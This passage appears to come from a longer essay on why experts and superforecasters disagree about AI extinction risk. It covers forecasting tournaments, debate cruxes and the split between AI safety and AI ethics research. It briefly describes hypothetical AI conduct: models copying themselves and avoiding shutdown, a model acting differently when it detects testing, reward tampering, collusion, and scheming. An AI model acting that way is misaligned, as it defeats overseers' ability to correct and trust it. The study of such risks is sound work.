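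Participants worked in teams, mostly by writing comments on one another's forecasts. The original call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". Rewarding accurate forecasts about extinction is difficult because they can't be checked until 2100, and no one could be paid if extinction occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the institute instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. This approach assumes that careful work brings everyone closer to the truth, so a good prediction of other people's careful answers is also a fair estimate of the truth.

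These were the final forecasts of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group gave less than | nearly 0 | 0.25% |
| Median | 0.38% | 3% |
| A quarter of the group gave more than | 1% | 12% |

The experts' median estimate of extinction risk is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the experts also disagreed among themselves, and their 75th-percentile estimate is 48 times their 25th-percentile estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

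Some participants blamed the format. One wrote in a comment on the institute's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Most of the dozen people on their team used anonymous usernames. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter who had read the full report noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

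Karger and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that people who will never be embarrassed by a wrong answer are free to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. These findings fit the explanation, but sceptics can look for confirmation just as easily.

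The experiment with odds of lightning deaths was part of the same project, but its participants were members of the public. A change of format lowered their extinction estimates nearly a millionfold. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, guessed that the format mattered less in the tournament because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much weaker effect would change the estimates greatly. Nobody in that exchange cited a test on experts.

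### Eight weeks on the other side's arguments

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and much more conversation. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the method adversarial collaboration. Opponents learn to state each other's case fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom the organisers expected to put it above 10 percent. Every two weeks each person had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other camp, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also got a reading list on AI risk and three question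 sessions with specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or at least a million years in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. An AI that permanently seized power but left eight billion people alive and prosperous would not count.

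| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected. These three might have lowered their forecasts even without debating the sceptics.

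### What one discovery would do to the gap

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the main dispute. The organisers wanted cruxes whose answers would be known by 2030. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising.

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, answered as follows.

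| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, as things stand | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds the abilities, Yael becomes much more worried, Blake hardly reacts, and they disagree more than before. If it finds nothing, Yael relaxes a little and the gap shrinks. To get the expected gap, one needs a single probability that METR finds them. The method takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which gives 22.2 percent, and the expected gap is then

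0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

So the best question in the study would bring this pair about one point closer. Rosenberg and colleagues put the remaining gap at 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 percent. Their figure differs slightly from the estimate here, apparently because they score disagreement on a logarithmic scale and apply the resulting percentage to the original 22.7 points.

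Even that point of progress depends on whose odds one uses. If the discovery has a 31.5 percent chance, as Yael believes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. A consistent forecaster can't expect her own view to move in a known direction, because if she did, she should change it now. Blake puts the chance at 15 percent, which lowers the expected gap to 20.9 points. The gap narrows under his odds because he expects better news than Yael does.

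The question's wording was also ambiguous. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's results asked whether "replication" meant starting a spare copy when one shuts down, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is far harder. One sceptic noted that the answer might be "yes, but only barely". Some concerned participants said a positive finding would make them less worried, since it would show the testers were doing their job.

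Other cruxes were less useful. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned it was whether five listed alignment researchers would. Each camp was most informed by people like themselves, and the median sceptic would not move if those researchers halved their estimates. Both camps saw a 5 percent chance of an agreed theoretical solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. Such a solution would lower the median concerned participant's estimate of extinction risk from 25 percent to 2 percent and leave the median sceptic's at 0.1 percent. Whether the US economy grows by 4 percent a year made no difference to the median person in either camp.

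### Why they did not converge

The 2022 plan failed to produce agreed estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too little time to absorb them. The second study makes that hard to believe of the sceptics, who did the most reading and moved by two hundredths of a percentage point. At the end, each side could also list the other's best arguments in roughly the other side's words. The study is a weaker test of Alexander's explanation for the concerned participants, who spent fewer hours and had no matching course of sceptical reading. Three of the eleven concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, so the two sides may have understood each other less well than the lists suggest.

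Much of the disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected 2045 to be the year AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future, while the median sceptic expected 2450. The two camps came close to agreeing on the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. But that question also counted outcomes less severe than extinction, including a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being, so one can't tell how much of the gap closed because of the extra nine centuries. Including less severe outcomes doesn't close the gap by itself, since the median estimates for an AI disaster that kills more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 were 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics.

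The different dates reflect different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being is difficult. The concerned group began from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. Comparisons that seemed obvious to one group seemed loose to the other, and the sceptics distrusted any long chain of theoretical steps. Rosenberg and colleagues found that disagreements about AI often traced back to such differences. This account is plausible, although "worldview" can easily become a label for whatever disagreement the other explanations fail to explain.

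Because of how participants were selected, the estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent do not represent the views of experts and forecasters at large. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already heard many arguments about AI in an earlier tournament without raising their estimates above 1 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved concerned participants. In the larger tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter argued that an expert who agrees to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers is probably more open than most to unusual ideas. But selection does not explain why two people fail to converge once they start debating.

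The participants met Miller's condition of social calibration, that people use terms in the same sense, about as well as anyone ever will. They shared a definition detailed enough to specify world output in 2022 dollars. Vague language was therefore not the main obstacle to consensus, and a better definition of "safe" would probably not have produced one among these 22 people.

### How the short-term forecasts have fared

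By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
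| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it came earlier than either group expected. Over all 38 questions, though, the groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected more change in every field, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate. Individual forecasters in both groups also did no better than a rule that predicts no change.

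The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts in the second round included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so forecasts of society's response to AI don't come only from machine-learning engineers. A critic found that the institute had misdescribed the answers to a question about how the panel itself would later judge events, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

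In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, scored its forecasts and several others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts somewhat less, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. In September 2026 AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, though Todd notes that formal validation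 could take several years. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some others had different results. He says himself that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* mentions a benchmark on which forecasters overestimated progress. Still, the errors in forecasting capabilities are large, and nearly all are underestimates.

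The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that the two groups had moved closer on AI's likely impact by 2040. Over nine months, the experts' average rating on a ten-point scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. AI came close within weeks. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

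The two groups now roughly agree on how likely moderately bad events are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent.

### From benchmarks to extinction

The institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their views on any long-run risk. This weakens the case for trusting the experts more about extinction because they were less wrong about AI. The result isn't decisive, because the accuracy score combines questions about hydrogen prices with questions about AI benchmarks, and the AI questions mostly test whether participants expected fast progress.

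A more basic reason for doubt is that the two groups in the 2023 study disagreed almost entirely about how dangerous very capable AI would be, rather than whether it would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. The chance of a catastrophe from such AI is roughly the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Dividing each group's final median for catastrophe by its figure for arrival puts the chance of catastrophe, given such AI, at about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned group. A sceptic could therefore have forecast every benchmark score correctly and still have given the 0.13 percent estimate.

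Speed matters somewhat, since fast progress leaves less time to prepare. The panel's experts estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They put it at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. If the sceptics of 2023 accepted the same fivefold increase, their estimate would rise from 0.12 to 0.6 percent. The missed forecasts also count against the sceptics' premise that the world changes slowly, though the economy has so far behaved much as they expected. The missed forecasts don't count against their other premise, that killing everyone is hard.

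Two of the lesser cruxes from 2023 seem to have come true already. One was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, to which the sceptics gave a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent. Todd notes that AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. The other was about AI's skill at forecasting, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best models are now statistically level with superforecasters on short-run questions. By the participants' own answers, the mathematics should leave the median risk estimates at 20 percent for the concerned group and 0.12 percent for the sceptics, and the forecasting skill should leave them at 26 percent and 0.20 percent. Even these major advances would therefore leave the disagreement almost unchanged.

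### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such forecasts. They say a forecaster has only a few ways to convince a doubter. Insurers use records of similar cases, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can combine physics with counts of small asteroids to estimate the danger from large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how societies lose control of machines. That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which a doubter could trust if the forecaster had a good track record.

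They say a good record can't show skill with very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true chance of an event, and another does too but never goes below 1 percent. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by very little. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference in their scores is on the order of 0.01², while luck makes single scores vary by about 0.3. Telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts, or about a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score. This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and a rough estimate for the logarithmic rule is nearer 100,000 questions, still far more than the tournament's 172.

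Narayanan and Kapoor add that the estimates are probably too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a forecaster who says zero and is wrong receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic scoring rule. They also doubt that it helps to reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, because effort doesn't improve accuracy when there is little evidence to find. If forced to choose, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts. That advice now looks weaker than their other points, because the two groups scored equally overall and the superforecasters made larger errors on AI.

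They don't object to forecasts of benchmarks or economic effects, which forecasters can learn from. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they show who predicts AI progress consistently well. That is true, but forecasts of progress were not in dispute, which weakens the reply. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes a more modest case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says both groups might be wrong, but their numbers give people a place to start and a way to say where they differ. The story of Blake and Yael supports him, because without numbers nobody would have discovered that the METR question would settle so little between them.

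The harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government can't avoid acting on some estimate. A reader asked how, if the uncertainty is so great, they could also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Their general answer is that a legitimate state owes people a justification they can't reasonably reject when it limits their freedom, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. That is a respectable political principle, but it is also a value judgement, of the kind Rudner described, about which error is worse. Someone who fears extinction more than overregulation will place the burden elsewhere.

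Not everyone in the low camp would draw the same conclusion either. On Jeffrey's rule, a 20 percent chance of catastrophe is worth taking only if the loss is less than 4 times the benefit, and a 0.12 percent chance only if the loss is less than about 830 times the benefit. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than a thousand times as bad as the benefits are good would refuse both. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as the method's danger, because a large enough loss lets even an invented probability justify drastic measures. One participant in the sceptic group took the opposite view, writing that a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity dies and a 25 percent chance are both "too damn high", so policymakers should respond to them in the same way.

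## The division between AI safety, AI ethics and general AI research

The people in the 2023 debate shared a definition of catastrophe and spent weeks on one another's arguments. Most AI researchers never do either with colleagues outside their specialty. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts a talk that Scott Aaronson gave in Texas in November 2022. Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, had just taken leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He told the audience that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

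Broadly, AI ethics researchers study the harm that existing systems do to people, such as hiring software that favours men. AI safety researchers study how to keep systems reliable and under control, including systems far more capable than today's. In this sense, "AI safety" names one community and does not cover all research on harm from AI. Most AI researchers belong to neither group.

### How specialties lose touch

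In *The Road since Structure* (1991), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn compared the growth of scientific specialties to the splitting of one biological species into two. Populations of birds become separate species once they can no longer interbreed, and Kuhn argued that groups of scientists become separate specialties once their vocabularies classify the world so differently that some of one group's sentences have no exact translation in the other's terms. A scientist can learn the second vocabulary, as one learns a foreign language, but few have the time. Kuhn accepted the poorer communication because he thought a group with its own vocabulary could solve problems that outsiders could not even state.

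Ethics and safety researchers often mean different things by an "explanation" of an AI system's output. When software refuses someone a loan, ethics researchers want an explanation that tells the applicant what to change or how to appeal. Safety researchers more often want to know which parts of the network produced the output, so that they can monitor and control it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that both groups treat the lack of explanations as a major risk but study it in these different ways. A panel drawn from both groups could therefore agree unanimously that AI systems must be explainable without having anything specific to recommend.

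The philosopher Elijah Millgram is more pessimistic than Kuhn. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), he argues that Enlightenment thinkers told people to think for themselves, and that the success of this project produced so much specialised knowledge that nobody can do so any longer. Specialists have to use results from fields whose standards of argument they can't judge, and they don't know the exceptions that everyone in those fields knows. The scientists who applied a model of alkaline clay to the acid peat of Cumbria made this kind of mistake.

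Accepting the claim that the invented frontier model M almost certainly won't help anyone carry out a pathogen attack requires several judgements. Somebody has to decide whether M's biology is correct, whether novices could follow it at a laboratory bench, whether the filters withstand skilled attackers, whether the sample of test requests was large enough, and whether M behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The list can easily reach ten questions, each belonging to a different specialty. If each specialist is right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all ten are right, each would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

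The figure of 60 percent rests on the strong assumption that the ten specialists' errors are independent. If they always go wrong together, the chance that all ten are right is 95 percent, and if no two ever go wrong together, it is only 50 percent. The conclusion can also be right even if a specialist is wrong, since a biologist who overrates M's ability in biology has erred on the safe side. The chance that all ten are right is therefore lower than the chance that the conclusion is right, but usually neither the minister who reads the conclusion nor any of the specialists can tell how much lower.

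### When division helps

Philosophers have also argued that a divided community finds the truth more often than a united one. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) starts from the observation that if every scientist works on the most promising method, nobody works on the second most promising, which may be the one that succeeds.

Take ten research teams and two methods (the numbers are invented). If all ten teams use method A, it has a 60 percent chance of success. If seven use A and three use B, A has 55 percent and B has 30. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

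1 − 0.45 × 0.70 = 68.5%.

The community does better when three teams work on method B, even though everyone, including those three, thinks it is worse than method A. Kitcher adds that ambition can produce this split. Each of ten teams working on A has about a 6 percent chance of getting the credit, while each of the three on B has about a 10 percent chance, so a team that cares only about credit has a reason to switch to B.

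*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), by Kevin Zollman, reports a related result from computer simulations. The simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two treatments, each using whichever looks better on the evidence they have seen. Suppose the new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and the old one 50 percent. In about one in six trials with ten patients, the new treatment will cure four or fewer. If every scientist hears of such a trial at once, they may all return to the old treatment and produce no more evidence about the new one. If each hears only from two neighbours, some won't hear of the result and will keep using the new treatment. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right. One of his examples is the 1954 study that turned doctors away from the bacterial theory of ulcers.

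The diversity has to be temporary, hence the word "transient". In Zollman's model, scientists who start with very strong convictions and communicate little stay divided for too long. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later showed that sparse communication helps only when the question is hard, meaning that the treatments are nearly equal, the trials are small or there are few scientists. On easier questions, it is better for everyone to hear every result.

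These results are consistent with the calculation about ten judgments, because that calculation concerns a chain of judgments that must all be right, whereas Kitcher's teams all work on one problem. If ten specialists independently answer the *same* yes-or-no question, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that fewer than six are right is about 1 in 16,000. Dividing the work helps when different groups study the same question and outsiders can recognise a success, as they can with a cured patient, but it causes problems when each group supplies one link in a chain and no one can test the whole. A safety verdict on a frontier model is mostly a chain, while research on making such models safe is closer to Kitcher's case. The same division of the field could therefore help researchers invent safeguards while making it harder for them to agree whether those safeguards are good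 enough.

### What the two camps hold against each other

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, reduce the quarrel between safety and ethics researchers to two complaints. Ethics researchers complain that worry about unlikely future disasters diverts limited money, talent and public attention from the people AI harms today, who are often poor or from minorities. Safety researchers and engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too broad for a programmer to know what to change in a model.

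The distraction argument depends on whether AI safety and AI ethics compete for the same resources. It has force when a parliamentary committee has only one day for AI, because time spent on one is taken from the other. But donors who give because they fear extinction might otherwise give to pandemic preparedness, in which case fairness research loses nothing. Philosophers have begun to examine the argument more carefully than newspapers do. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) includes it among three common arguments against the existential-risk view.

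The complaint about scope is fair for only some recommendations. A law can give people the right to appeal against an automated decision even if no one has written a formula for justice. Many safety researchers would accept "make AI pursue human values" as a summary of their goal, but that goal is no easier to program than justice.

The camps are often discussing different safety claims, so they don't contradict each other. M might be useless to terrorists and still give worse medical advice to women than to men. But the claims sometimes interact. For example, the filter that stops M from discussing pathogens might also block many innocent questions from biology students who write in imperfect English. Making the filter stricter would then reduce the risk of misuse but increase the unfairness to these students, and neither camp could settle the right level alone.

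Researchers in these fields also disagree about what counts as "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI is AI safety research. This definition would include most of AI ethics, but they point out that it conflicts with how people in the field use the term. A poll of "AI safety experts" would get different answers depending on which usage the pollster followed.

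Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey still left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. Both are probably too small to have changed the survey's headline result, a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction. Together they publish about 250 papers a year, which at the usual number of authors per paper would have added perhaps 800 people to a list of 20,000. At the survey's response rate of 14 percent, about 110 of them would have answered. Even if all 110 had put the chance of extinction below 5 percent, the new median would have fallen at about the 48th percentile of the existing answers, which is still 5 percent. Mitchell's objection matters more if one thinks that each specialty should count equally, however many members it has, but there is no agreed rule for weighting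 specialties.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, nine of them general conferences on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics or security. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", then used a language model to remove papers that matched by accident. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, so only about 6 percent of the papers dealt mainly with either subject.

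A paper that matched only safety terms counted as safety, one that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics, and any other counted as mixed. The two camps were almost equal in size, with 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers, and another 609 papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then recorded who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Their main result is that 83.1 percent of these co-authorships were between people in the same camp, compared with about 51 percent if authors had picked partners without regard to camp.

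The division is real, but the 83.1 percent figure makes it look sharper than it is. Among safety researchers, 73.5 percent of ties stay inside the camp, and among ethics researchers 68.2 percent do, so more than a quarter of each group's collaborations are with the other camp. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 percent are "mixed". The three published percentages for ties fit together exactly if every tie is either within one of two camps or between them, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have dropped the mixed authors from this count or to have assigned each of them to a side. If they dropped them, they left out the people most likely to have collaborated across the division. But the label is broad, since a single ethics term across ten safety papers is enough to make an author mixed.

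Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps depends on a few people. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have written separate papers with the same colleague, that colleague connects them in two steps. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of researchers from opposite camps and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors. As a check, they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the authors and counted again.

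| | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between camps that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Routes between camps that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs from opposite camps within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 1 percent is about 46 people. When the same authors are sorted at random into two camps, over half of the routes between the camps still run through these people (second column). A few prolific authors hold together almost any research field. Roytburg and Miller report that the share of routes through the top 1 percent falls to zero after the 100 best-connected authors are removed, and they call the connection extremely fragile. But the 100 removed authors include the whole top 1 percent, and the share also falls to zero with shuffled labels.

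The last row of the table is better evidence of a barrier because the real figure is clearly lower than chance, but the barrier is modest. Only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics are that close, so a typical ethics researcher is slightly nearer to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher. Safety researchers are closer together, at 23.6 percent.

The study also leaves out journals, preprints and company reports. Researchers can read each other's work without writing papers together, and Roytburg and Miller did not examine whether safety and ethics researchers cite one another.

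### What the two literatures are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the contents of papers instead. They took 1,770 papers from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three risks from a long list.

Some risks appeared almost entirely in one literature. Ethics papers covered software that manages workers, data that companies collect without consent, and the lack of any way to appeal against a decision. Safety papers covered systems that tamper with their own reward signal, improve themselves or collude with other systems. But seven kinds of risk were common in both, including poor benchmarks, weak regulation, opaque training data, malicious use and the lack of explanations.

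Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to measure how similar the two sets of abstracts were in each year. The abstracts have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. This may be a sign of convergence or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, more scientists may now be using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

Together, the two studies suggest that the camps increasingly work on the same problems without collaborating. If two groups with different training and different friends independently conclude that current benchmarks are unreliable, their agreement is good evidence for that conclusion on both Miller's and Zollman's accounts. But if the groups never discuss their findings, their agreement may go unnoticed.

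*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review by the same pair, questions whether fear of extinction is central even to AI safety research. In November 2023 they searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, followed references from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 of 2,783 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers on existential risk, alongside work on machines that resist correction.

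"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, such as aviation safety. It argues that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who would otherwise help, misleads the public about the field, and gives people who doubt that AI will cause extinction a reason to oppose safety measures. The last point seems right and matters for consensus, because a large majority might support a test for faulty medical software, but fewer would if they also had to endorse a forecast about superintelligence.

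The review is less convincing as a description of the field. One of its search terms was "robust", which is bound to bring in papers on noisy data. People who worry about extinction often don't publish in journals, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they left out the web forums where much of that discussion happens.

### A community with its own schools

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies the people whom the review missed. It describes a community that grew out of effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and out of concern for the distant future. It says four activities hold the community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a student who joins a reading group, adopts ideas from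 the forums, chooses a career based on them, and goes to work for an AI company. Members now work in industry, universities and policy organisations, so a government's adviser, the adviser's sources and the independent reviewer can all come from the same small community.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how young AI safety researchers train outside the universities, in programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. (Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research it describes.) Applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold over three years. Many of these researchers post their results on LessWrong, a web forum. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked such researchers why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers,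 others that they were too busy, and others that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

This separation has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Reviewers at the big conferences are overworked, and some use chatbots to do their reviews. For most of two decades, academics also treated fears about advanced AI as a fringe interest, so people who had those fears had to organise themselves or give up. Zollman's model supports roughly this approach, in which a minority that everyone else thinks is wrong keeps its distance and goes on collecting evidence.

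This separation means that outsiders don't catch mistakes. Researchers quoted in Transformer warned that the study of "scheming", meaning AI that secretly pursues its own aims, could repeat the errors of the 1970s, when psychologists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into the apes' gestures. Language researchers also complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods. By Miller's test of social diversity, agreement within the safety community is weak evidence, however careful its members are. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the community came to its conclusions, which can't show that those conclusions are false. The same analysis would apply to AI ethics, which has its own conferences, heroes and career paths, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study it in depth.

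### Whether knowledge makes experts worry

Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge, asked whether experts might disagree about existential risk from AI because they have read different things. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had written to. Two thirds were academics.

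Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that will probably try to preserve itself. The first group also wanted more powerful systems sooner.

Field then asked how well people knew four ideas from the safety literature. One, "instrumental convergence", is that very different goals lead to common sub-goals. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make paper clips would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to avoid being switched off. Another, "scalable oversight", means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A third, "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that AI should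 aim at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| Idea | Know it well or fairly well | Have heard only the name, or not even that |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Field writes in his summary that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but his results show that this is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the name.

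He also reports that 77 percent (78 percent in the summary) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent of the same people agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since one can think a danger is exaggerated and still want engineers to keep it in mind. The apparent consensus across the field therefore includes very little agreement about how large the danger is.

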